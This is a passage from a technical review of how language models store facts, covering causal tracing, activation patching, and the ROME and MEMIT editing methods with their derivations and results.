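They also conjectured that "any fact could be equivalently stored in any one of the middle MLP layers." Earlier work had found that a transformer's layers can be swapped with little change in behaviour, and they inferred from this that no middle layer has a special role. Hase and colleagues cite contrary work in which swapping layers arbitrarily did great damage to a model.

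If the conjecture is right and any middle layer could hold the Space Needle's location, a successful edit at layer 18 would support the claim that middle MLP layers can hold facts, but it would provide little evidence of where the model stored this fact before the edit.

### Why knowledge neurons appeared in the top layers

Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, whereas causal tracing points to GPT's middle layers. These results may not conflict, because the two groups examined different token positions. The closest equivalent in GPT to BERT's blank is the final token, where Meng and colleagues also found the largest effects in the upper layers, although mostly from attention. Looking for knowledge neurons at the last subject token in BERT would test this explanation directly, but Dai and colleagues didn't do that.

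The models also differ, since BERT uses context on both sides of a token. At "le", the words that follow may already indicate that the question is about a city, which would make general information about the subject less useful there. However, reading in both directions doesn't seem to remove the early site. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to LLaDA and Dream, which also use context on both sides, and to two left-to-right models. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late one at the answer position, mainly in attention. Dream may have inherited the pattern, since its training started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model.

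Another possible reason is the scoring method. Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients. When Meng and colleagues applied that technique to whole states in GPT-2 XL, the maps were scattered and showed neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers. But a simpler gradient-based score, activation multiplied by gradient, found the same early site as tracing in the four models just mentioned. Token position is probably the main explanation, with architecture and scoring method as possible contributors.

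### Noise or a different subject

Meng and colleagues also tried corrupting the token after the subject as well, drawing the noise from a uniform distribution, and matching it to the actual mean and covariance of the embeddings. The maps kept their shape, though the effects were smaller. Noise of only one standard deviation hardly lowered the answer's probability, so there was little to restore. Later researchers haven't always used the same amount of noise. For GPT-J, Hase and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.094, nearly four times the 0.025 that Meng and colleagues used.

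All of these variants still corrupt the subject with noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with replacing the subject with another real one. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted one "The Colosseum is in". They assembled 145 such pairs, matched for length, from the facts of Meng and colleagues. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared when the subject was swapped. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

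Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information. Noisy embeddings never occur in training, so the model's components may stop working normally. Their evidence comes from a different task in GPT-2 small, where the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the names were swapped, the heads worked the same way but picked the other name. When noise was added, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't conclude that the results with noise are illusory. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave sharper peaks than adding noise, by up to a factor of four.

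The two corruptions also test somewhat different things. Noise hides everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a famous building in a European city. Swapping in the Colosseum keeps this shared information and changes only what distinguishes the two buildings. The restored MLP outputs must then outweigh a specific rival answer, "Rome", which the rest of the network still supports. A weaker peak with the swap suggests that the middle MLP layers contribute much general information about the subject, and that their contribution to the particular answer is less concentrated than the original maps imply.

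### Probability or logit difference

The choice of metric matters in a similar way. The indirect effect uses the probability of the right answer alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which compares the model's raw scores (logits) for the right answer and a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome}) = \ln \frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Rome})}$$

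Suppose restoring a state raises the probabilities of both "Paris" and "Rome" from 1% to 10%. The state's effect is 9 percentage points when measured by probability but zero when measured by logit difference, because the state carries the information that the answer is a European capital but not which one. Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. If corruption has already pushed that answer's probability close to zero, restoring such a component can't lower it much further.

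Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of the MLP layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the effects at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

A ratio above 1 means that the last subject token had a larger effect than the middle tokens. When noise was used to corrupt the subject and the effect was measured by logit difference, the middle tokens had the larger effect. Swapping the subject for another one, instead of adding noise, weakens the evidence for a peak in the middle layers but strengthens the evidence that the last subject token is important.

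### One layer or a window of layers

Restoring a single MLP output had so little effect that Meng and colleagues restored ten at once. The peak they report "at layer 17" is therefore the combined effect of restoring layers 13 to 22. Hase and colleagues usually restore five.

To measure how much the window adds, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring neighbouring MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the peak effect of restoring them together was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring one layer at a time gave a weak peak or none in the middle layers, whichever corruption and metric they used.

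The difference could arise because the layers in a window together do something that none of them can do alone. That would tell us how the model recalls facts, and it would fit the view of Meng and colleagues that information builds up over several layers. But the difference could also be a by-product of the method, because a wide window keeps corrupted information out by preventing any of the restored layers from being affected by the corrupted subject. Under either explanation, a peak on a windowed map shouldn't be read as a property of the layer at its centre.

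### Tracing in newer models

Researchers have since found the early site in many models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The GPT and Llama models mostly matched the original result. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token also had a large effect, sometimes larger than restoring MLP outputs.

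As in the freezing experiment, Choe and colleagues then cut off the layers where the effects were most concentrated. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, cutting off attention reduced the average indirect effect by 8.25%, and cutting off the MLP layers reduced it by 83.55%. Although this suggests that Qwen relies on its MLP layers after all, the researchers concluded that the test was too weak for attention, which can route information around a blocked layer. They then tried a stronger intervention. They zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens at that position were related to the subject. In most Qwen models, zeroing early attention sharply reduced the count, and they took this to mean that Qwen stores a substantial part of its facts in attention.

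A simpler explanation is that attention is the only way for "le" to receive "Space" and "Need". Without it, a model couldn't list anything about the Space Needle, wherever it stored the information. Restoring early attention would have a large effect because it delivers the clean name. Meng and colleagues suggested something like this for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL and may have to assemble the name in one or two of them. The stronger test also doesn't divide the model families neatly, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 showed the same pattern as Qwen.

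*Too Late to Recall* (2025) also reports attention alongside MLP layers at the early site. It uses attribution patching, a faster, gradient-based approximation of tracing, and finds both the early and late sites in every language model tested. In LLaVA models, which extend a language model to accept images, only the late site was active when the subject came from a picture. The early site therefore seems to depend on the model reading the subject's name, which fits the idea that early and middle MLP layers respond to particular names.

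In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) tests whether tracing can narrow a fact down to one expert. In a Qwen3 model, one expert in layer 44 had a larger effect than comparable experts, even after the researchers equalized the size of the restored vectors. In Mixtral, the expert they selected had no larger effect than others, and reproducing the layer's effect required restoring all the experts the router had chosen.

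### Whether each fact has its own layer

Although the average effect peaks at layer 15, the original data suggest that the peak layer varies a good deal from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the best state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, it raised the answer's probability to 19.5% on average, a gain of 11 points. Using layer 15 for every prompt gained at most 8.7 points. Some of the difference is chance, because picking the best of 48 layers for each prompt inflates the average. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many peaks in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20, well away from the average. They then tested separately whether edits work better in a fact's own peak layer.

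The peak can also move when only the wording changes. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced a handful of prompts in GPT-2 XL. For the Eiffel Tower's location, the peak was at layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle's location, it moved between layers 18 and 14. The sample is small, and the peaks stayed in the same broad region. But the weights are the same for every wording, so a peak that moves by eight layers can't mark where a fact is stored. It depends on how the model processes the sentence. In Mixtral, the strongest layer also changed between sets of facts. Layer 19 was strongest on the facts used to choose a layer, but layer 21 was slightly stronger on new ones.

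Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs for a given fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, swapping subjects instead of adding noise. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they took states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They let some layers process Merkel's name and gave the others the states for Gates, looking for a small set of layers that still produced "German". On average the set contained about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. In 80.1% of cases in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, they also found a second set that worked. The second sets were longer and reached deeper into the network. In Llama they ended around layer 14, while the first sets ended around layer 5.

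This supports part of the any-middle-layer conjecture, since different layers can evidently do the same job. But the layers weren't interchangeable one for one, because the second sets had to include more layers. A layer in this experiment also includes attention, and a layer may be necessary because it transforms the subject's representation without storing anything about Merkel. Hochman and colleagues add that the second sets may play no part when the model runs undisturbed. Their results concern facts that training had already spread across the network, whereas the conjecture is about what a single middle layer could hold. Meng and colleagues tested that by choosing one layer and trying to write a new fact into it.

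## ROME: writing one fact into one layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes only $W_{proj}$, the second matrix of one middle MLP layer. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory that returns a value (the layer's output) for each key (the layer's neuron activations). Suppose the key for "Space Needle" returns a vector that leads the later layers to "Seattle". With the right replacement vector, the model would answer "Paris" instead. The hard part is changing the value for that key while leaving the values for other keys nearly the same.

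### A matrix as a memory

The idea of using a matrix this way dates from 1972. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, proposed multiplying each key by its value to get a small matrix and then adding all these matrices together. With keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, and leaving out a constant, the memory is

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

To recall a value, one multiplies the matrix by its key:

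$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j^T k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i^T k_j)$$

If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, the first bracket is 1, the others are 0, and the memory returns exactly $v_j$. If the keys overlap, the output also includes some of the other values, which Kohonen called crosstalk. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, described the same scheme as a model of the brain, in which the connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities. In both versions, each entry of the matrix contains a little of every pair, which is very different from storing a fact in four neurons.

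Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, found a better way to fill the memory by choosing the matrix $W$ that minimizes the total squared error $\sum_i \|v_i - Wk_i\|^2$. Recall is then exact as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. In GPT-2 XL, this is possible for at most 6,400 keys, because each key has 6,400 entries. A layer that stores more associations than that generally has to approximate them.

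Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, turned the idea into a method for editing image-generating networks. They treated one layer as a memory whose keys describe the context at a location in the image and whose values describe the shapes to draw there. In one edit, the user copies a helmet from a rider and pastes it onto a horse's head, and the edited network then draws hats on horses in new images. Another edit removed watermarks, which the original network drew visibly in the middle of 64 out of 1,000 church images and at the bottom of 26. Setting the 60 units most correlated with the watermark text to zero left 4 of the watermarks at the bottom and began to distort the churches. A rank-one change to the layer's weights removed all the watermarks with little other damage, which suggests that a direction across many units can be a better target for editing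 than the units themselves.

Bau and colleagues also made trees grow out of church towers in generated images. The training photographs are unlikely to have contained such scenes, so a clean edit can add an association that the layer never held. This matters for ROME because its counterfactual edits also add associations that training didn't supply.

### Deriving the update

Write the old keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left $W$ as the least-squares memory for these pairs. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the condition that such a matrix satisfies:

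$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

They now want a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ exactly and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as it can:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The standard tool for a problem with a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

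Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first condition from this one removes $V$. With $C = KK^T$, which is symmetric and which they assume to be invertible, what remains is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Putting this into the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ fixes Λ:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

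The numerator is the difference between the value we want and the value the matrix returns now. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. In GPT-2 XL, $W_{proj}$ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, and the edit generally changes all 10 million entries, although 8,000 numbers are enough to specify the change. Dai and colleagues' edit to a single knowledge neuron also has rank one, but its row vector is zero everywhere except at that neuron.

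The matrix $C$ records which neurons in the layer tend to be active, how strongly, and which of them are active together. Nobody has a list of the keys that a trained layer "stores", so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample. They ran the model on random Wikipedia articles and collected 100,000 keys, drawing on every token and not just names. The overall scale of $C$ cancels out of the update, so an average over the sample works as well as a sum. The sample must be large enough for $C$ to have an inverse. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) points out that MEMIT, which uses the same kind of matrix, needs at least 6,400 linearly independent keys when each key has 6,400 entries.

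The derivation starts from the assumption that the layer is a least-squares memory, but the same update follows without it. Bau and colleagues begin with a plainer goal, which is to change one output of the layer while disturbing its outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \|(\hat W - W)K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Solving this gives the same formula, which is valid for any matrix, regardless of what training put there. So evidence that MLP layers are memories for facts has to come from which keys, values and layers make the edits succeed, not from the fact that the formula works.

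### A worked example

Take a layer with only two neurons and two outputs, and let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that each key returns itself. Let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the $C$ we would get if the key (1, 0) had occurred four times in the sample and the key (0, 1) once. At present $k_*$ returns (1, 1), so the gap is (0, 2). Next, $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25. Dividing the gap by 1.25 gives Λ = (0, 1.6), and the update is

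$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Value before | Value after | Shift in second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | 1.6 |

The edited key overlaps equally with the other two, yet the rare one moves four times as far. If we had ignored $C$, each would have moved by 1. The total disturbance, which weights each squared shift by how often its key occurs, would then have been 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5. With $C$ it is 4 × 0.16 + 1 × 2.56 = 3.2, the smallest that any matrix satisfying the constraint can achieve.

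In general, the edit shifts the value of any other key $k$ by

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = \Lambda\,(k_*^T C^{-1} k)$$

The bracket is a single number that measures how much $k$ overlaps with the edited key, after discounting directions common to most text. Keys with no overlap keep their old values. The values of all other keys shift along the direction of Λ, and these shifts differ only in size and sign. So if an edit to the Space Needle spills over to another Seattle landmark with a similar key, it adds a smaller multiple of the same change that makes the model answer "Paris". This is why it makes sense to check neighbouring subjects for damage.

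### From a fact to a key and a value

To use the formula on a real fact, Meng and colleagues need a key for the subject and a value for the new answer.

The key comes from running the model on text that ends with the subject's name and recording the neuron activations at the last subject token. These activations depend somewhat on what precedes the name, so they put short random texts $x_j$, generated by the model itself, in front of it and take the average:

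$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The paper's main text reports 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix reports 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Leaving the prefixes out lowered ROME's overall benchmark score from 89.2 to 86.1, and longer prefixes made almost no difference.

The value comes from an optimization. The researchers replace the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, let the rest of the network run, and adjust $z$ by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. The loss has two parts:

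$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + \lambda\, D_{KL}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\right)$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place and $P$ is its ordinary prediction. The first part is small when the new answer $o^*$ is likely after the prompt $p$, "The Space Needle is in the city of", again with random prefixes. The second part penalizes changes to the model's prediction after $p'$, "Space Needle is a". It is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where the model starts treating the subject as a different kind of thing. The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that assigned the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

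The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05, which requires the new answer to have a typical probability of at least 95%. The model's weights stay fixed until $k_*$ and $v_*$ are ready, when the formula writes them into $W_{proj}$. The whole edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics processor.

### An error in the released code

For two years, the code that most researchers used for ROME did not quite follow the formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, were trying to explain why certain single edits wrecked a model so thoroughly that it repeated one word forever. They found nothing in the mathematics that would cause it, but the code used two different keys. In some places it had the average over prefixes, $k_*$, and in others the key for the prompt with no prefix, which we can write as $k_o$:

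$$\Delta = (v_* - W k_o)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

This hardly matters when the two keys are similar, but when they barely overlap, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes very large. In the two-neuron example, if the key without a prefix were (1, −0.2), the denominator would drop from 1.25 to 0.05. The matrix would still return (1, 3) for that key, but for (1, 1) it would return (1, 81).

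In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found and measured the same mismatch. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for those that broke the model. After a single bad edit, perplexity on a sample of text could rise from 69 to about 26,000. In nearly all of the bad cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was one token long and stood at the very start of the prompt. In these models, the first token has very different activations from the same word later in a text. The problem is mostly absent in Llama 2 because its tokenizer puts a special token first, and removing that token brings the collapse back.

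Both groups corrected the code by using the averaged key throughout. The published results for ordinary edits remain valid. Gupta and colleagues found that, across 5,000 separate edits, the correction raised the overall score from 89.3 to 92.2 in GPT-J and left it almost unchanged in GPT-2 XL.

Yang and colleagues found that the corrected method no longer broke GPT-2 XL, but for the troublesome subjects the model gave the new answer only 5% of the time. When they put random text before the test prompt, the model gave the new answer every time, though it still did so for only 17% of paraphrases. The method had stored the edit under the key that a subject's name produces in the middle of a text, but the name produces a different key at the start. ROME therefore attaches the new value to a pattern of activations, which ties it to the Space Needle only as far as the name reliably produces that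 pattern.

### The relation is not in the key

ROME is meant to write the triple (Space Needle, located in, Paris), but the key represents only the Space Needle. The state at "le", the subject's last token, can't depend on later words, so "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce the same key, and the edited layer returns the same new value for both. The relation is used only in optimizing that value, to find a vector that yields "Paris" when the prompt asks for the city. The drift penalty covers only the prompt "The Space Needle is a", so nothing in the formula makes the new vector keep what the old one contributed to answers about the architect or the height.

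(There is a small exception. In a template like "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the relation comes before the name. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), in practice the key comes from text that ends with the subject inside the prompt, so words like "headquarters" can influence it.)

The same arithmetic limits how many facts ROME can write about one subject. If a second edit gives the Space Needle a new architect, it uses nearly the same key as the first edit and so replaces the value that the first edit wrote. The first edit is lost unless the new value happens to preserve it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) calls this same-subject editing and notes that researchers usually edit only one relation per subject, which could hide the interference.

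So ROME overwrites what the layer contributes for a subject and relies on later layers to pick out the part that answers the question. It has no separate slot for each triple. This fits the hypothesis Meng and colleagues drew from causal tracing, that middle layers supply a set of properties and attention selects among them. It fits less well with the idea that the model stores triples that can be swapped for one another.

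### The value is not read out of the model

A second feature of the method further weakens the inference from editing to storage. ROME uses gradient descent to choose $v_*$ for its effect on the final answer. It then subtracts the old value, $Wk_*$, without checking whether that value had anything to do with Seattle.

The edit can therefore succeed even if "Seattle" comes entirely from other layers, as long as the new vector outweighs their contribution. Gradient descent may well find such a vector, since it has 1,600 numbers to adjust.

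Bau and colleagues' image edits are more informative in this respect, because the new value in their interface is a copy of features the network produced elsewhere, such as the helmet's. The closest equivalent for ROME would be to take the layer's own output for a landmark in Paris, use it as the new value for the Space Needle, and see whether the model then places the Space Needle in Paris. That would test whether the layer's ordinary values encode locations, whereas an optimized value tests only whether some vector can make the later layers produce "Paris".

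According to *SUIT* (2025), most later methods edit several layers instead of one, but they still take the key from the last subject token and find the new vector by gradient descent, so the same caution applies to them.

### Edits at every layer and token

Meng and colleagues repeated the edit in GPT-2 XL, each time taking the key from a different combination of layer and token. The results are better evidence of where the model stores facts than the success of one edit.

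The edits worked best at the last subject token, where both generalization and specificity peaked in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Edits at other tokens failed on paraphrases, changed the model's answers about other subjects, or did both. Causal tracing had placed the peak effect of MLP outputs at the same token, around layer 17. Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation that the MLP layers at this site store the associations, and as support for their account of how they do so, with the subject as the key and its properties as the value.

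But there are reasons to expect this match even if the original fact is stored elsewhere, starting with the choice of token. At "Space", the key is the same for the Space Needle and the Space Shuttle, so an edit there should affect both. After the name, the key also reflects the wording of the question, so an edit there should fail when the wording changes. The last subject token is therefore the natural place to attach any fact to a subject, whether or not training stored the Space Needle's location there.

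A similar argument applies to the layers. An edit made too early may come before the network has finished combining the tokens of the name, and one made too late may come after attention has copied the relevant information to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the attention effects at the final token peaked around layer 32. A new value written between these two points can still reach the answer. The sweep may be measuring where an edit can take effect as much as where the fact was already stored. Edits also succeed at layers well away from the traced peak.

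Meng and colleagues also tried editing attention. They fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices at layer 33, near the centre of the late site, limiting how far each weight could move. The edited model would output that the Eiffel Tower is located in Rome. But when the prompt was "What is the Eiffel Tower?", its output described the tower as a symbol of France, whereas the model edited by ROME produced "the symbol of Rome". Meng and colleagues interpret this to mean that late attention handles the choice of words while the MLP layers hold the fact.

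However, this comparison changes both the part of the network and the editing method. The same kind of constrained fine-tuning also generalized poorly on MLP weights, with 49% success on paraphrases in GPT-2 XL, compared with 96% for ROME. Fine-tuning may therefore explain some of the failure in attention.

### ROME in a model without MLP layers

If ROME works because MLP layers are the model's store of facts, it should work poorly in a network without them. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) ran this test in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, although their aim was to see whether the methods carry over to Mamba, a language model that replaces both attention and MLP layers with a single repeated block. Each block has three large matrices. $W_a$ feeds a path that carries information forward from earlier tokens. $W_g$ computes a gate that controls how much of that information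 gets through. $W_o$ turns the combined result into the block's output, which goes into the residual stream.

ROME needs only a matrix and a key, so Sharma and colleagues could apply it to each of the three matrices at every layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using 2,000 counterfactual edits. All three gave high scores over a range of early to middle layers, and $W_o$ did best overall. Edits to $W_a$ generalized poorly in the early layers, and edits to $W_g$ failed suddenly at some middle layers.

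Tracing only partly predicted these results. When the researchers restored one type of state at a time, none had strong effects only at the last subject token, as MLP outputs do in GPT. The gate came closest, which would suggest editing $W_g$, but its effects were weak. The block's output had strong effects at both the early and the late site. Sharma and colleagues correctly point out that the success of editing $W_o$ agrees with the output's larger effect at the last subject token, but a better result for $W_g$ would have agreed with the gate's pattern.

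Edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$ generalized less well after about layer 43. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues blocked information from passing from the subject to later tokens, which was especially damaging to the answer around layers 43 to 48. So the edits fail at about the depth where Mamba passes on the subject's information, as we would expect if the sweep measures which layers can be edited in time to affect the answer.

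Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from the task rather than the architecture. A model that reads from left to right can't recognize a subject until its name is complete, and information about the subject is useful from then on, so recall tends to happen at the end of the name. This explains why the last subject token matters in both kinds of network. Successful rank-one edits also aren't specific to MLP layers. Researchers could insert new facts by editing any of three different matrices in Mamba, and it would be odd to conclude that the old fact had been stored in all three.

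### One fact, in one direction

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. They noted that they had not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and that an edited model will also generate plausible but unfounded details about the new fact.

The edits also work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so altering both takes two edits. Meng and colleagues say that the model stores the two statements separately. That may be right, but ROME would behave this way in any case, because it writes to one subject's key at a time and the second prompt has a different subject, Seattle.

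ROME's remaining limit is that it writes only one fact at a time. It can be applied repeatedly to the same model, but each update slightly shifts the layer's output for every overlapping key. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J. With the original code, the final model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for only 62% of the edited facts. The corrected code raised this to 98%, but damage to neighbouring subjects still accumulated. The right answer remained the more probable one for 81% of those subjects when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, but for only 60% after all 5,000 edits.

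## MEMIT: writing thousands of facts across several layers

MEMIT, ROME's successor, extends editing from one fact at a time to thousands. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to write 10,000 facts at once into GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. MEMIT fits all the new facts together by least squares, whereas ROME forces one fact to hold exactly. It also divides the change over several MLP layers. Writing thousands of facts tests how well a layer can keep them distinct, and spreading each one over several layers raises the question of whether a fact is stored in a single place.

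### Fitting many facts at once

Write $K_0$ and $V_0$ for the keys and values that a layer already holds, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ for the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix that fits both sets as well as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

As in the derivation of ROME, Meng and colleagues assume that training left the old matrix $W_0$ as the least-squares fit to the old pairs, so that $W_0 K_0 K_0^T = V_0 K_0^T$. Writing the new matrix as $W_0 + \Delta$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

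$$(W_0 + \Delta)(K_0 K_0^T + K_1 K_1^T) = V_0 K_0^T + V_1 K_1^T$$

Subtracting the condition on $W_0$ removes $V_0$:

$$\Delta\,(K_0 K_0^T + K_1 K_1^T) = (V_1 - W_0 K_1)\,K_1^T$$

With $C_0 = K_0 K_0^T$, and $R = V_1 - W_0 K_1$ for the gaps between the values we want and the values the layer returns now, the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

As with ROME, Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. They average $kk^T$ over the sample and multiply the result by a weight λ. The scale of this matrix cancels out in ROME, but it matters in MEMIT, which adds $C_0$ to the sum of $kk^T$ over the new keys. A sum over *n* old keys is *n* times their average, so λ stands in for the unknown number of associations the layer already holds. They set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J.

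In the two-neuron example from the previous section, raising λ protects the other keys but weakens the edit. ROME moved the second entry of the edited value from 1 to the requested 3. With the same $C$ as its $C_0$, MEMIT moves it only to 2.11, but it shifts the common key's value by 0.22 instead of 0.4 and the rare key's by 0.89 instead of 1.6. Doubling λ would move the edited entry only to 1.77 and shift the other values even less. GPT-J shows the same tradeoff, with specificity improving and efficacy and generalization falling as λ rises. The combined score was best at a λ of around 10,000.

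### Dividing the change over layers 3 to 8

To choose the layers, Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts in GPT-J and repeated the experiment with frozen MLP outputs. Freezing made the largest difference over layers 3 to 8, and they edit all six. (ROME edits only layer 5 in this model.)

For each fact, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a vector that produces the new answer when added to the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. This vector can be up to three quarters as long as the original state. MEMIT then edits the layers in order. If *L* is the last layer, here 8, layer *l* is assigned the part of the vector still missing, divided by $L - l + 1$. After each layer's edit, the model is run again to measure what is still missing, because what earlier layers add changes the output of later ones.

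Suppose the total gap is 12 units. MEMIT assigns layer 3 a sixth of it, or 2 units. If layer 3 writes exactly that, layer 4 is assigned a fifth of the remaining 10, which is also 2, and so on through layer 8. But the least-squares update usually falls short of its target. The table shows what happens if each layer achieves only 80% of its share (an invented figure) and the later layers otherwise don't react.

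| Layer | Gap left | Divided by | Share assigned | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.00 | 6 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 10.40 | 5 | 2.08 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 8.74 | 4 | 2.18 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 6.99 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.86 |
| 7 | 5.13 | 2 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 3.08 | 1 | 3.08 | 2.46 |

The shortfalls pass to the later layers, and in the end only 0.62 of the 12 units is missing.

### Ten thousand facts

The first large test used 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. An answer counts as correct only if it is the model's top prediction. Specificity is the model's accuracy on unrelated questions.

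| GPT-J after 10,000 zsRE edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

With MEMIT, the model learned nearly all of the facts, and its accuracy on the unrelated questions barely changed. After 10,000 ROME edits, the model could answer hardly any of those questions.

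The zsRE scores may overstate how much the model learned, because the edits and the tests are both phrased as questions. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited zsRE facts with ROME and tested them as sentences to complete, and the model failed about 70% of the time. For example, it learned to answer "1904" when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but it completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

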